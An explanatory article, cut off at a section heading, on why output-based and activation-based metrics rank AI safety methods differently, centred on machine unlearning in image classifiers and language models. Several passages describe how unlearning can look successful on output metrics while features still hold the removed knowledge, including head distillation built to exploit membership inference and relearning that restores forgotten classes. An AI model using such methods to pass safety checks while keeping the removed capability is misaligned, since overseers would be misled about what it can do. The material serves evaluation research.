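# When behavioral and internal metrics rank AI safety methods differently

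## What behavioral and internal metrics measure

AI safety methods make a trained AI model less likely to cause harm, or help people notice when it is about to. Unlearning methods remove particular knowledge or training data from a model. Jailbreak defenses stop users from getting a model to answer requests it would otherwise refuse. Steering methods push a model's outputs toward or away from a trait while the model runs, and lie detectors flag deceptive answers. Researchers score the many competing methods of each type and favor the ones that score best. Some scores are based on a model's outputs and others on the numbers inside it. The two kinds of score sometimes rank the same methods differently, and then the choice of method depends on which kind researchers use.

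### Layers, weights and activations

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of functions called layers, each of which takes the previous layer's result as its input. Each layer contains weights, which are numbers that training adjusts and that then stay the same for every input. The values a layer computes for a particular input are its activations. Researchers usually mean the same thing when they refer to a layer's "representation" or "features". *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023), a survey of ways to compare networks, arranges activations in a table with one row for each of N inputs and one column for each of a layer's D neurons. Many internal metrics start from such a table.

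A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In its last step, it computes a raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary and converts these logits into probabilities for the next token.

### Three kinds of measurement

A behavioral metric is a score that researchers compute only from a model's outputs. Examples include accuracy and attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which a jailbreak obtains a harmful answer. A judge, often another language model, decides which answers count as harmful. Behavioral metrics are easy to compute and need no access to the model's internals, but results on the tested inputs may not hold for other inputs. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out that behavioral tests can confirm the presence of a capability but cannot verify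 its absence, which is what unlearning is meant to achieve.

A static internal metric is a score that researchers compute by reading a model's activations or weights without changing them. In an intervention test, they change the activations or weights and measure how the model's outputs change.

One study of corrupted text supplies an example of each. Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Perturbations Propagate*, damaged passages in six ways, among them random characters, keyboard typos and shuffled tokens, and fed them to GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. Their behavioral metrics included negative log-likelihood, which rises as the model gives the text a lower probability. Their static internal metrics included the similarity between a layer's activations on the clean and the damaged passage. For the intervention test they used activation patching. They ran the model on damaged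 text, replaced the output of one attention head (GPT-2 has 144 of these components, which move information between tokens) with its value from the clean run, and calculated how much of the damage went away:

recovery = (score after patching − score on damaged text) / (score on clean text − score on damaged text) × 100%

Recovery is 0% if restoring a head doesn't change the output, and 100% if restoring that head alone undoes the whole effect. Comparing activations alone could show that the head's values had shifted, but not whether the shift affected the output.

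Intervention tests often produce an ordinary behavioral metric. In a relearning test, for instance, researchers briefly fine-tune an unlearned model on some of the removed material and measure how quickly its old accuracy returns. In *Erased, but Not Gone*, Yong, Ong and Chan (2026) did this to image classifiers with five examples. Because the fine-tuning changes the weights before accuracy is measured, the result is evidence about what the unlearned model's weights still held.

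The distinction between reading activations and intervening on them matters because a layer can contain information that the rest of the network doesn't use. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) notes that a classifier can succeed on activations that have no causal connection to the output. Barez and colleagues warn that even a causally confirmed mechanism does not necessarily give reliable control over the behavior, and that an intervention that works in one setting may fail in another.

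### The main tools

A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's activations to predict a label, such as whether a statement is true. It multiplies each activation by a learned number, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. The model stays frozen while the probe is trained. The standard objection to probes is that, because of this separation, training a probe doesn't establish that the model uses the information the probe found. Belinkov (2021) calls the separation a "disconnect" in *Probing Classifiers*.

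AUROC, a common way to grade a probe or any other detector, is the chance that a random positive case gets a higher score than a random negative one. For example, four deceptive answers and five honest ones make twenty pairs of one deceptive and one honest answer. If the detector gives the deceptive answer the higher score in seventeen of those pairs, its AUROC is 17/20, or 0.85. Guessing gives 0.5. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so researchers can use it to compare a probe with a monitor that reads text, but it doesn't show how many lies a detector will catch at the threshold its operator picks.

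CKA, short for centered kernel alignment, measures how similar two sets of activations are, from 0 to 1. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, introduced it as a tool for comparing networks. Run the same n examples through two models, record one layer of each as the tables X and Y, and subtract from every column its mean. Then

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

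where ‖·‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. For two layers of one neuron each, this is just the squared correlation between the neurons. For wider layers it amounts to asking whether pairs of examples that lie close together in one model also lie close together in the other. Rotating one model's activation space, or scaling it evenly, leaves CKA unchanged. Stretching some directions more than others does change it, and Kornblith and colleagues wanted it that way. They proved that a measure which ignores every invertible linear transformation, stretching included, stops telling layers apart once a layer has at least as many neurons as there are examples (given activations of full rank). The price of keeping scale is that a few high-variance directions can dominate the score, which is why Chan and colleagues dropped the five most variable dimensions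 before computing it.

Membership inference attacks use a model's outputs to guess whether an example was in its training data. They exploit models' tendency to be more confident on examples they trained on. In unlearning research, the examples come from the forget set (the data the method should remove) rather than the retain set (the data it should leave intact). Some researchers run a variant on activations instead of outputs, so a membership inference score can be either behavioral or internal.

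A steering vector is a direction v that researchers add to a model's activations h to make its outputs show more or less of a concept. The result is h + αv, where α sets the strength. Researchers often compute v by taking the average activation on texts that show the concept and subtracting the average on texts that don't. They can use v for two kinds of measurement. Projecting activations onto v to see how strongly the concept registers gives a static internal metric, while adding v and scoring the resulting text is an intervention test. The best direction for reading a concept may not be the best one for changing outputs.

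### Why outputs do not fix internals

Behavioral and internal metrics can disagree because a model's outputs do not determine its activations. A network consists of a feature extractor h, which covers every layer but the last, and a readout g, so its output is g(h(x)). If the readout is a matrix W and some nonzero direction z satisfies Wz = 0, then W(h + z) = Wh, so adding z to the features does not change the output.

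Yong and colleagues use this to prove a result about unlearning. They start from a retrained reference, a model trained without the forget set, and add z to its features on forget-set examples only. The altered model gives the same outputs as the reference on every example, but its features on the forget set have all shifted by z, and the shift is visible in almost any linear projection. Image classifiers have many directions like z. A ResNet-18, a standard small classifier, has 512 features before its readout, so with ten classes at least 502 dimensions of feature space have no effect on the outputs. The proof shows that such a model can exist, but how often real unlearning methods produce one is an empirical question.

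*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two networks that draw the same picture of a skull. Each network takes a pixel's coordinates and outputs its color, so the picture shows the network's behavior on every possible input, and no test of the unaltered networks' outputs could tell them apart. One network came from Picbreeder, an open-ended search that evolves images, and the team trained the other by ordinary gradient descent to draw the same skull. When they plotted each hidden neuron as an image, they found that the two networks build the picture in radically different ways. The evolved network divides it neatly into parts, while the trained network's pieces are scattered and tangled. Changing weights also revealed the difference, because single concepts in the picture were far easier to vary in networks like the evolved one.

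Language models complicate the argument because their last layer has fewer features than outputs. GPT-2 computes scores for some 50,000 tokens from roughly a thousand features, so few if any changes to those features leave its output unchanged. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) restates a known theorem for this case. If two models give identical probabilities for every token on every input, and the features and readout vectors span the whole feature space, then the last-layer features of one model are an invertible linear transformation of the other's. A linear probe's weights can be adjusted for that transformation, so in principle linear probes can read the same information from either model. CKA can still fall below 1 because it is sensitive to stretching, so some CKA gaps reflect a change of coordinates with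 no gain or loss of linearly readable information.

Real models match only approximately, and the guarantee does not hold for approximate matches. Nielsen and colleagues prove that the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two models, the usual measure of the gap between probability distributions, can be arbitrarily small even when no linear map aligns their features. In their construction, both models put nearly all the probability on the same correct label but differ in which wrong labels lie nearby in feature space. The wrong labels have such tiny probabilities that this difference barely affects the divergence. The team found a similar pattern in classifiers they trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes.

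Comparing models by their logits restores part of the link between outputs and internals. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026) show in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* that two models with close logits must have similar last-layer features. They also bound the squared distance between logits by the Kullback–Leibler divergence multiplied by 4(log τ)²/τ, where τ is a lower bound on the probability that the models give to any output. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, τ cannot exceed 1/50,000, so the multiplier is above twenty million and the bound is useless in practice. In their experiments on distillation, the training of a student network to imitate a teacher, students that matched the teacher's probabilities lost concepts that a linear probe could read in the teacher, while students that matched its logits kept more of them. Most safety evaluations record something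 coarser than probabilities or logits, such as the share of requests a model refuses, and so constrain the internals even less.

*Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (2026) proves that outputs nearly determine the features in earlier layers, up to rigid motions, if the later layers don't stretch or shrink small distances too much, a condition that is hard to test.

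In their survey, Klabunde and colleagues explain that a difference in behavior implies an internal difference more reliably than the reverse. If two models behave differently, their activations must differ at some layer, unless the final readout accounts for all of the difference. Even then, a particular internal metric can miss it. For example, rotating a model's features without adjusting the readout changes its outputs, but the CKA between the original and rotated features stays at 1. They conclude that "one generally cannot expect functional and representational measures to correlate", where functional measures are those that compare outputs.

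### When two metrics reverse an order

Take two metrics, m1 and m2, both oriented so that higher is better, and two items, A and B. The metrics reverse A and B when

(m1(A) − m1(B)) × (m2(A) − m2(B)) < 0

The product is negative exactly when one metric favors A and the other favors B. A product of zero means at least one metric is tied. Kendiukhov (2026), in *Quantifying Ranking Instability Across Evaluation Protocol Axes in Gene Regulatory Network Benchmarking*, applies this criterion to changes in test protocol and restates it. A change reverses the ranking when it works against the original leader by more than the original lead, so narrow leads are easier to reverse.

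Comparing rankings requires deciding which scores count as better on each metric. For attack success rate, lower is better, so changing the sign is enough to make higher scores better. The right direction is less obvious for membership inference, because the attack has some success even against a model that never saw the forget set. Suppose the attack flags 30% of forget-set examples as training data in a reference model retrained without them, 28% under method A and 5% under method B. B ranks first if lower is better, but A ranks first if closer to the reference is better.

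Kendall's tau summarizes agreement over a whole list. Call a pair concordant if both metrics put it in the same order and discordant if they reverse it. For n items without ties,

tau = (concordant pairs − discordant pairs) / (n(n − 1)/2)

Kendall's tau is the number of pairs that two metrics order the same way, minus the number they order differently, divided by the total number of pairs. It runs from −1 for opposite rankings to +1 for identical ones. Suppose a behavioral metric ranks three methods A, B, C and an internal metric ranks them B, A, C. The metrics agree on the order of A–C and B–C but disagree on A–B, so tau is (2 − 1)/3, or about 0.33. With three methods and no ties, tau can take only four values (1, 1/3, −1/3 and −1), so it measures agreement only coarsely for the short lists of methods common in safety papers. When ties occur, researchers use a corrected version, tau-b. *LexRubric*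 (2026), a benchmark of legal tasks, gives the denominator for tau-b.

Reversals also occur between metrics of the same kind. In the GPT-2 experiments of Chan and colleagues, two behavioral metrics ranked random characters and random tokens in opposite orders at a 30% corruption rate. Random characters changed the generated text more (0.88 against 0.58, where 0 means no change), but random tokens raised negative log-likelihood more (to 8.57 against 7.21). Across all six types of corruption, the two metrics rank ten pairs in the same order and five in opposite orders, for a Kendall's tau of 0.33. A reversal between a behavioral and an internal metric is therefore, on its own, only weak evidence of a gap specific to outputs and internals.

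Tau can also overstate how well two rankings agree. *Do learned image captioning metrics generalize?* (2026) splits tau into two parts. One measures how well a metric separates the worst captions from all the others, which depends on AUROC, and the other measures how well it orders the rest. On one test set, the first and easier task accounted for about 70% of the best metric's tau, and reporting the parts separately changed which metrics ranked highest. The same could happen with safety methods. If a list includes a method that severely damages the model, nearly every metric will rank it last. Agreement on the pairs that include this method raises tau, but the metrics may still rank the better methods differently.

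Rank reversal differs from verdict disagreement, in which one metric passes a method and another fails it. Suppose the pass marks are 0.90 on a behavioral metric and 0.80 on an internal one. If method A scores 0.98 and 0.60 and method B scores 0.95 and 0.50, both pass the behavioral metric and fail the internal one, but A ranks first on both, so tau is 1. If the internal scores were instead 0.85 for A and 0.90 for B, both methods would pass both metrics, but the internal metric would rank B first. Many papers that report a conflict between outputs and internals show only verdict disagreement, which can be a good reason to distrust every method on the list but gives no reason to choose a different one.

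Studies also differ in what they rank. Some rank models by safety, others rank prompts by harmfulness, and Chan and colleagues rank kinds of damage to text. Reversals in these rankings can show how two metrics behave, but only a ranking of methods bears directly on which method to use. A detector can be either a method or a measuring instrument, depending on its use. If a company plans to deploy a lie detector, the detector is a method, and ranking detectors helps the company choose one. A probe that researchers use to grade unlearning is a measuring instrument, and finding a better probe does not establish which unlearning method is best.

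## Unlearning in image classifiers, where a retrained model gives the standard

Image classifiers are small enough that researchers can retrain one from scratch without the data to be forgotten. The retrained model provides a target value for any metric, behavioral or internal. Researchers rarely have such a reference for large language models.

### Seven methods and ten retrained networks

Yong and colleagues started with a ResNet-18 trained on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 and tried to make it forget one of the ten classes, airplanes. For reference, they trained ten networks on the other nine classes, each with a different random seed. Training all ten took 59 minutes on one A100 GPU. They kept one more retrained network out of the reference group as a check.

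They tested seven unlearning methods. SCRUB trains a copy of the network to imitate the original on the retain set and diverge from it on the forget set. UNSIR damages the weights with noise that maximizes error on the forgotten class, then repairs the network with retained images. Boundary Shrink, Amnesiac and SSD also mainly target the outputs. POUR-P and POUR-D target the features. POUR-P projects the last layer of features and leaves earlier layers unchanged.

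Five of the seven methods worked, judged by their outputs. SCRUB, Amnesiac, SSD, POUR-P and POUR-D cut accuracy on airplanes to 0.02% or less and kept accuracy on the retain set above 96%. UNSIR also made its network stop recognizing airplanes, but the network classified only 27.55% of retained images correctly. Boundary Shrink's network still recognized 13.55% of airplanes.

For the internal comparison, the team computed CKA on airplane images between every pair of the ten retrained networks. Most pairs scored between 0.777 and 0.836, which is roughly how similar two networks are when neither was trained on airplane images. To account for chance variation among the ten networks, the team resampled them 10,000 times and recomputed the interval each time. They flagged a method if it fell outside the interval in at least 95% of the resamples. The held-out retrained network fell outside in 0.09%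 of the resamples, and all seven methods fell outside in every resample. The best method, POUR-D, reached a CKA of only 0.630.

Five further measures, including CKA on retained images and the direction in which the average features had moved, gave nearly the same result. Only POUR-P went undetected on any of them, with two inconclusive results on the retain set. Five methods pass on outputs and none passes on features, so the two kinds of metric disagree so far only about whether methods pass.

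The mismatch shows up mainly in the last layer of features. In the three earlier blocks, even the original network had a CKA of about 0.9 with a retrained one. The team found similar mismatches on CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, but used only one retrained reference for each dataset, so they had no calibrated interval.

### One table, two values of tau

The five methods that kept the classifier working can also be ranked. The ranking excludes UNSIR and Boundary Shrink because they broke the network, and a broken network can score well by accident. UNSIR's membership inference rate of 20.1%, for example, is closer to the retrained network's 26.3% than the rate of any of the five. Yong and colleagues report the figures below for the five methods, and the distances from 26.3% are calculated from those figures.

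| Network | Membership inference | Distance from 26.3% | Forget-set CKA | Linear probe on airplanes | Epochs to relearn airplanes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCRUB | 40.2% | 13.9 | 0.517 | 46.0% | 4–5 |
| POUR-D | 11.0% | 15.3 | 0.630 | 70.2% | 15–16 (2 of 3 runs) |
| POUR-P | 10.8% | 15.5 | 0.627 | 83.4% | not tested |
| SSD | 4.9% | 21.4 | 0.603 | 70.2% | 25–35 |
| Amnesiac | 4.2% | 22.1 | 0.087 | 74.7% | no recovery in 3 runs |
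| Retrained | 26.3% | 0 | 0.800 | 45.1% | 44–48 (7 of 10 networks) |
| Original | 81.1% | 54.8 | 0.580 | 98.2% | – |

Suppose first that a lower membership inference rate is better, which is how the team marks it. The order is then Amnesiac, SSD, POUR-P, POUR-D, SCRUB. Forget-set CKA gives POUR-D, POUR-P, SSD, SCRUB, Amnesiac. Five methods make ten pairs. The two metrics agree on three of them (SSD, POUR-P and POUR-D each beat SCRUB) and reverse the other seven, so

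tau = (3 − 7) / 10 = −0.4

Now suppose that the best rate is the one closest to the retrained network's. The order becomes SCRUB, POUR-D, POUR-P, SSD, Amnesiac, which is exactly the first order backwards. Every pair flips. Seven now agree with CKA, and the three that don't are SCRUB against POUR-D, POUR-P and SSD:

tau = (7 − 3) / 10 = +0.4

Nobody has rerun anything. The measurements are the same, and the sign of tau depends entirely on what counts as a perfect score.

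Neither value is reliable, because with five methods, chance alone can easily produce a tau of this size. The positive value also depends on the membership inference rate of a single retrained network. If that network had scored 25.4% instead of 26.3%, both POUR methods would have been closer to it than SCRUB was, and tau would have been +0.8.

The right ideal depends on why someone wants the data gone. If the purpose is to honor a deletion request, the target is a network that never saw the data. The attack flags about a quarter of the airplanes in such a network, so a rate of 4.2% is also a sign of tampering. If the purpose is to remove a dangerous capability, a lower rate may be better, even below the retrained network's level. Forget-set CKA is then an odd internal metric to pair with the attack rate, because CKA measures resemblance to the retrained network, whatever that network can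 do. The −0.4 compares a score for one goal with a score for the other, which is easy to mistake for a conflict between outputs and internals. Even after a team settles on an ideal, its choice among the five depends on how it combines the columns.

### Internal metrics that disagree with each other

For the probe column, Yong and colleagues trained a probe on each network's features with all ten original labels and measured the share of airplanes it recognized. The probe on the retrained network recognized 45.1%, although that network had never trained on an airplane, because features learned from other images are partly useful for recognizing airplanes.

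SCRUB ranks fourth of the five methods on CKA but scores almost the same as the retrained network on the probe. POUR-P ranks second on CKA and last on the probe. The probe and CKA agree on the order of four of the ten pairs of methods and disagree on five, with one tie, for a tau-b of −0.11. Although both are internal metrics, for these five methods the probe agrees more with the behavioral metric, closeness to the retrained network's membership inference rate, than with CKA. The probe and the behavioral metric agree on seven pairs and disagree on two, for a tau-b of 0.53.

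The definitions explain a good part of this. Forget-set CKA compares airplanes only with other airplanes, after subtracting their average features. Moving all the airplanes together through feature space therefore leaves the score unchanged, so it would also miss the constant shift that the team uses to prove that outputs don't determine features. A probe has to separate airplanes from the nine other classes, so it depends heavily on where the airplanes lie as a group. SCRUB moved the group much as retraining does. The two shifts have a cosine similarity of 0.925, compared with 0.956 for the held-out retrained network, and SCRUB's shift is about 1.07 times as long as retraining's. But SCRUB failed to reproduce how airplanes are arranged relative to one another.

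A low CKA with the retrained networks is also weak evidence that a network retains information it was meant to lose, because a method can score low by scrambling features as well as by keeping them. The original network, which recognizes 98.65% of airplanes, has a CKA of 0.580 with the retrained networks, which is higher than SCRUB's score and far higher than Amnesiac's.

The relearning test measured how many epochs of fine-tuning on five airplane images it took for accuracy on unseen airplanes to reach 90%. Networks unlearned with SSD and POUR-D reached that level well before any retrained network. They also kept 77–83% accuracy on the other classes, compared with 36–58% for the retrained networks that also reached it. For these two methods, the mismatch in features accompanied a practical weakness.

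Amnesiac did not recover in any of its three runs, although it has by far the lowest CKA of the five methods and should have been the easiest to reverse if CKA tracked recoverable knowledge. Across the four methods tested, the order from slowest to fastest recovery (Amnesiac, SSD, POUR-D, SCRUB) matches the membership inference ranking when lower is better. It agrees with the CKA ranking on two pairs of methods and reverses the other four, so the intervention test did not support the internal metric.

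That result rests on only three runs per method, and three of the ten retrained networks also failed to recover. SCRUB's fast recovery is also misleading. A network can recognize 90% of airplanes by labeling nearly every image an airplane, and SCRUB's accuracy on every other class had fallen to 0% by the time it reached the threshold.

### How a network forgets without changing its features

A network can stop predicting a class while its features still separate that class cleanly from the rest. *An Illusion of Unlearning?* (Gao, Unal and colleagues, 2026) explains how, starting from neural collapse, a pattern that appears late in training. The features of each class k cluster tightly around their average, μₖ. These averages spread out symmetrically, and the last layer's weights for each class, wₖ, align with that class's average.

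The team measured this alignment after unlearning. It survived for the retained classes and broke for the forgotten one, which they call feature-classifier misalignment. They also proved that breaking it is the best solution for one common method, gradient ascent on the forget set, if the network has collapsed and the class averages don't move. The optimal weights for the forgotten class k and each retained class i are then

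wₖ = −(1 − γ)μₖ and wᵢ ∝ αμᵢ + βμₖ

with α, β and γ between 0 and 1. An image of the forgotten class still has features at μₖ, and wₖ now points in exactly the opposite direction, a cosine of −1. Every retained class has a cosine above −1. A classifier that picks the class with the highest cosine will never pick k, so accuracy on the forget set is zero, with the features just where they were.

If that is what happens in practice, retraining only the last layer should work as well as retraining the whole network, and it mostly does. On CIFAR-10, assigning random labels to the forget set and updating the whole network gave 0% accuracy on the forgotten class and 92.93% on the rest. Updating only the last layer gave 0% and 93.39%. These figures are averages over forgetting each of the ten classes in turn. The second network keeps the original's features, because only its last layer changed, but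 neither accuracy score gives a reason to distrust it.

Gao and colleagues then probed networks unlearned in full. Five of their seven methods had exactly 0% forget accuracy, but probes on those five reached accuracies between 61.8% and 92.6%, compared with 94.0% for the original network. This is mainly a verdict disagreement, because the five methods tie on forget accuracy and so have no order to reverse. Plain fine-tuning on the retain set does produce small reversals. For example, it left forget accuracy at 47.67%, much worse than random labeling, but its probe accuracy was slightly lower (89.7% against 92.5%).

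Larger reversals appear when the team repairs the misalignment. Their class-mean-features classifier fixes each class's weights to that class's average features, so a method can no longer forget by changing the direction of those weights. With this classifier, UNSIR's forget accuracy worsened, rising from 0.48% to 12.91%, but its probe accuracy improved, falling from 85.3% to 31.2%. Four of the five methods they modified changed this way on single-class CIFAR-10, scoring worse on outputs and better on the probe. The fifth, NegGrad+, which combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set, got worse on both.

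"Better" again assumes that lower probe accuracy is better. The retrained networks in this study had a probe accuracy of 77.4%. Ordinary UNSIR is 8 points from that figure, and the modified version is 46 points from it. Gao and colleagues accept this and argue that an unlearning method can outdo retraining, since a retrained network's features transfer to the forgotten class anyway. On CIFAR-100, probes recognized the forgotten class 85.2% of the time in networks that had never trained on it and 75.0% of the time in the original networks, so probe accuracy there can't be a measure of leftover memory.

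A probe score also means little without the score of a retrained network from the same experiment. The retrained network scores 45% in one of these CIFAR-10 studies and 77% in the other. The studies differ in training recipe and in the number of classes targeted for forgetting.

### An index of leftover information

*An Information Theoretic Evaluation Metric for Strong Unlearning* (Jeon, Jeung and colleagues, 2026) begins with head distillation, a method designed to get misleadingly good scores on output metrics. It freezes every layer except the last and trains that layer to copy the original network's outputs with the forgotten class's logit set to minus infinity. On CIFAR-10 this takes 6.2 seconds, while the paper's five comparison methods take 30 to 60 times as long. Its membership inference rate was 8.6 points from the retrained network's, closer than any of the other five (9.1 to 14.7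 points).

Their internal metric, the information difference index, is meant to catch this. Let Y record whether an image belongs to the forget set. At each layer they estimate the mutual information I between the activations and Y, which is how much the activations reveal about Y. They do this by freezing the network up to that layer and training the remaining layers afresh to tell forgotten images from retained ones. Then they add up the differences over the later layers:

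index = Σ(I for the unlearned network − I for the retrained one) / Σ(I for the original network − I for the retrained one)

An index of 0 means the layers hold as much information about the forget set as the retrained network's layers do, and an index of 1 means they hold as much as the original network's. A negative index means they hold less than the retrained network's. Head distillation scores exactly 1.000 because it does not change the measured layers.

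So the method ranked first of six by membership inference comes last on the index, a true rank reversal. Across all 15 pairs of those six methods, the two metrics agree on six and reverse nine, five of which involve head distillation, for a tau of −0.2. Across the thirteen methods in the full results, they agree on 55 pairs, reverse 22 and tie on one, for a tau-b of about +0.43. The sign of tau therefore depends on which methods are included. Membership inference ordered most methods roughly as the index did, but it failed badly on one built to exploit it.

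The failure also occurred outside the artificial case. When the team removed 500 random images per class instead of a whole class, plain fine-tuning and SalUn (which updates only the weights most important to the forget set) both had a membership inference rate of 83.52%, but their index values were −0.069 and 0.861, respectively. A related test on whole-class forgetting suggests the index tracks usable information. The team gave each network a new last layer and trained it on 2% of the data. The retrained network reached at most 41% accuracy on the forgotten class, while networks unlearned with SalUn or random labels exceeded 82%.

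They also propose an unlearning method, COLA (collapse and align). It first pulls the features of each retained class into a tight cluster, so that forgotten images fall into those clusters and no longer form their own. Then it trains the whole network on the retain set to realign the last layer. COLA scored 0.010 on the index, the best of the thirteen, which is unsurprising because the people who designed the index also designed COLA to remove what it measures. COLA also came second on membership inference, at 12.64% against the retrained network's 10.64%, and kept 95.36% test accuracy, which is stronger evidence for the method. A team choosing COLA here would give up very little on either kind of metric.

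Jeon and colleagues also ran membership inference on activations instead of outputs and found it an unreliable alternative. On CIFAR-100, an untrained network with random weights scored 53.2%, almost the same as the retrained network's 52.9%. The untrained network scored −2.955 on the index.

### A hundred ImageNet classes

CIFAR-10 is a tiny dataset, and forgetting one of its ten classes changes a small network a lot. In *Are We Truly Forgetting?*, Kim, Cha and Kim (2025) removed 100 random classes from a ResNet-50 trained on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. They compared nine unlearning methods with a retrained network, using a behavioral score and an internal score. The behavioral score is the product of four terms, each equal to 1 minus the gap in accuracy on one dataset (training and test images from the forgotten and retained classes). The internal score is CKA multiplied by 1 minus the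 gap in how well the features support a nearest-neighbor classifier, using three other image collections.

The paper correctly reports that the order of methods depends on which score one uses, but the difference is small. Of 36 pairs, three reverse and two tie, for a tau-b of 0.80. All three reversals involve plain fine-tuning, which ranks sixth on outputs and third on features. DUCK, which pushes forgotten images toward the nearest wrong class, comes first on both scores (0.96 and 0.85). Pseudo-labeling, which relabels each forgotten image with the likeliest retained class, is second on both. Three wrecked networks at the bottom inflate the agreement, and without them tau is 0.60.

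The main finding is a verdict disagreement. Every method, including the two leaders, produced features closer to the original network's than to the retrained network's. But the internal score does not reliably distinguish a network that has forgotten the classes from one that has not been changed. The retrained network's features are very similar to the original's (an average CKA of 0.85), presumably because the other 900 classes are enough for a network to learn most of the same features. The original network scores 0.81 on the same formula, level with fine-tuning and ahead of three methods that did remove the classes.

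Kim and colleagues recognized the problem and designed a harder test. They removed the 100 ImageNet classes most similar to a separate collection of bird photographs, then measured features on the birds. With no near-substitutes left in the retain set, the retrained network's features moved further from the original's, and the two scores disagreed on the order of 11 of 36 pairs of methods, for a tau of 0.39. One reversal matters for choosing a method, since pseudo-labeling and DUCK both kept the network usable. Pseudo-labeling scored higher than DUCK on outputs (0.94 against 0.85) but lower on features (0.65 against 0.71). Five of the other ten reversals involve contrastive unlearning, whose accuracy on retained classes had dropped to 43%. The team reused settings tuned on the random classes, so that drop may reflect the tuning more than the method.

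### Whether retrained features are too strict a target

Whether an unlearned model's features need to match those of a retrained model depends on who can access its internals. If an attacker can only query the model, only its outputs can leak information, and Yong and colleagues grant that output metrics may then be enough. But they point out that many developers now release model weights, and that auditors checking a deletion may also have access to the internals. Anyone with the weights can undo head distillation just by discarding the last layer and training a new one.

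That reply works against methods that leave the features unchanged, but it doesn't show that every departure from a retrained network's features is a leak. Amnesiac departs furthest of the five working methods, yet relearning recovered none of what it had forgotten. The team rightly limits what it concludes from its test. A result outside the interval shows inconsistency with retraining, but one inside it doesn't certify that the network has forgotten. The team presents retraining as one of several standards for forgetting.

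For a safety goal, matching a retrained network can be too lenient a standard as well as too strict. Seven of the ten retrained networks learned to recognize airplanes from five pictures. If the forgotten class were a dangerous skill, a network that matched those seven perfectly could still relearn it from a few examples. A safety test should therefore measure how hard the skill is to restore, which doesn't require the network to resemble a retrained one. The retrained network is still useful as a baseline, because it shows how much of the recovery comes from general ability and how much from traces of the deleted data.

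The case for matching a retrained model is strongest when the purpose is privacy, but these experiments mostly remove whole classes, and a typical privacy request concerns one person's records. Kim and colleagues point out that deleting a single example is unlikely to change a network's features enough for CKA to detect. Membership inference, in contrast, tests individual examples, and Kim and colleagues, like Gao and colleagues, consider it poorly suited to judging whether a network has forgotten a class. Part of the disagreement between the two columns in the CIFAR-10 table may arise because one metric suits single records and the other suits whole classes.

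## Unlearning in language models, where knowledge can be suppressed or removed

Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026) write in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* that most studies of unlearning rely on indirect measures because retraining a large language model without the forget set costs far too much to repeat for every comparison of methods.

Without a retrained reference model, internal scores have no target value and relearning tests have no baseline. Researchers can still measure how far a model's activations have moved from the original's, but not how far they should have moved. A small distance may mean the knowledge is still there, while a large one may mean that the method removed the knowledge, hid it or broke the model.

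Knowledge is suppressed if a model no longer produces it but a small change to the weights, activations or prompt brings it back. It is removed if getting it back takes about as much work as teaching it to a model that never had it.

One way to get a reference model that never learned the knowledge is to use invented knowledge. In *OpenUnlearning*, Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025) use TOFU, a benchmark of questions about 200 fictitious authors. They fine-tune a model on all 200, make it unlearn some of them, and compare it with a model fine-tuned only on the rest, which takes little compute to train. WMDP (the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, is more relevant to safety, but this method doesn't work for it because models learn that knowledge in pretraining.

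### Where each method acts

*LLM Unlearning Under the Microscope* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) sorts twelve unlearning methods into three families. Nearly all the methods minimize the sum of two losses, one that drives forgetting and one that protects the retain set. The families differ in the forgetting loss.

Gradient ascent belongs to the first family, which works on the output probabilities. Ordinary training raises the probability π(y | x) of an answer y to a question x. Gradient ascent lowers it on the forget set by minimizing

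loss = log π(y | x)

This loss has no minimum, since a probability can always get closer to zero, so the method keeps pushing and often wrecks the model. Negative preference optimization (NPO) adds a brake. If π₀ is the original model's probability, its loss is

loss = (2/β) log(1 + (π/π₀)^β)

Differentiating the loss shows that each NPO step is a gradient ascent step multiplied by 2r/(1 + r), where r = (π/π₀)^β. The multiplier starts at 1 and shrinks toward 0 as the answer becomes less likely, but it shrinks slowly. With β = 0.1, the setting that Peleg, Alsheich and colleagues (2026) use in *The Geometry of Ignorance*, the multiplier is still 0.22 for an answer that has become a billion times less likely.

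Representation misdirection (RMU) ignores the output and works on the activations h of one intermediate layer:

loss = ‖h(forget text) − c·u‖² + α‖h(retain text) − h₀(retain text)‖²

Here u is a fixed random vector, c sets its length, and h₀ is the original model's activation. The first term pushes activations on forget-set text toward a meaningless point, and the second keeps activations on other text close to their original values. Peleg and colleagues apply the method at layer 7 of models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The loss depends only on the layers up to that one, so later layers get no gradient and keep their original weights. Any knowledge stored in those later layers remains, but they receive scrambled input on forgotten topics.

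The third family trains the model to refuse. "I don't know" methods fine-tune the model on refusals to forget-set questions, and a variant of direct preference optimization (DPO) trains it to prefer the refusal to the real answer.

This suggests which metrics will favor which methods. Gradient ascent and NPO should do well on any metric computed from the probability of the forgotten answer, including membership inference if lower scores count as better. RMU should do well on measures of how far activations have moved from the original model's. Refusal training should look better when a judge reads free-form answers than when a script checks which multiple-choice option the model gives the highest probability, since a model can learn to say "I don't know" and still rank the correct option first.

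### Four regimes of forgetting

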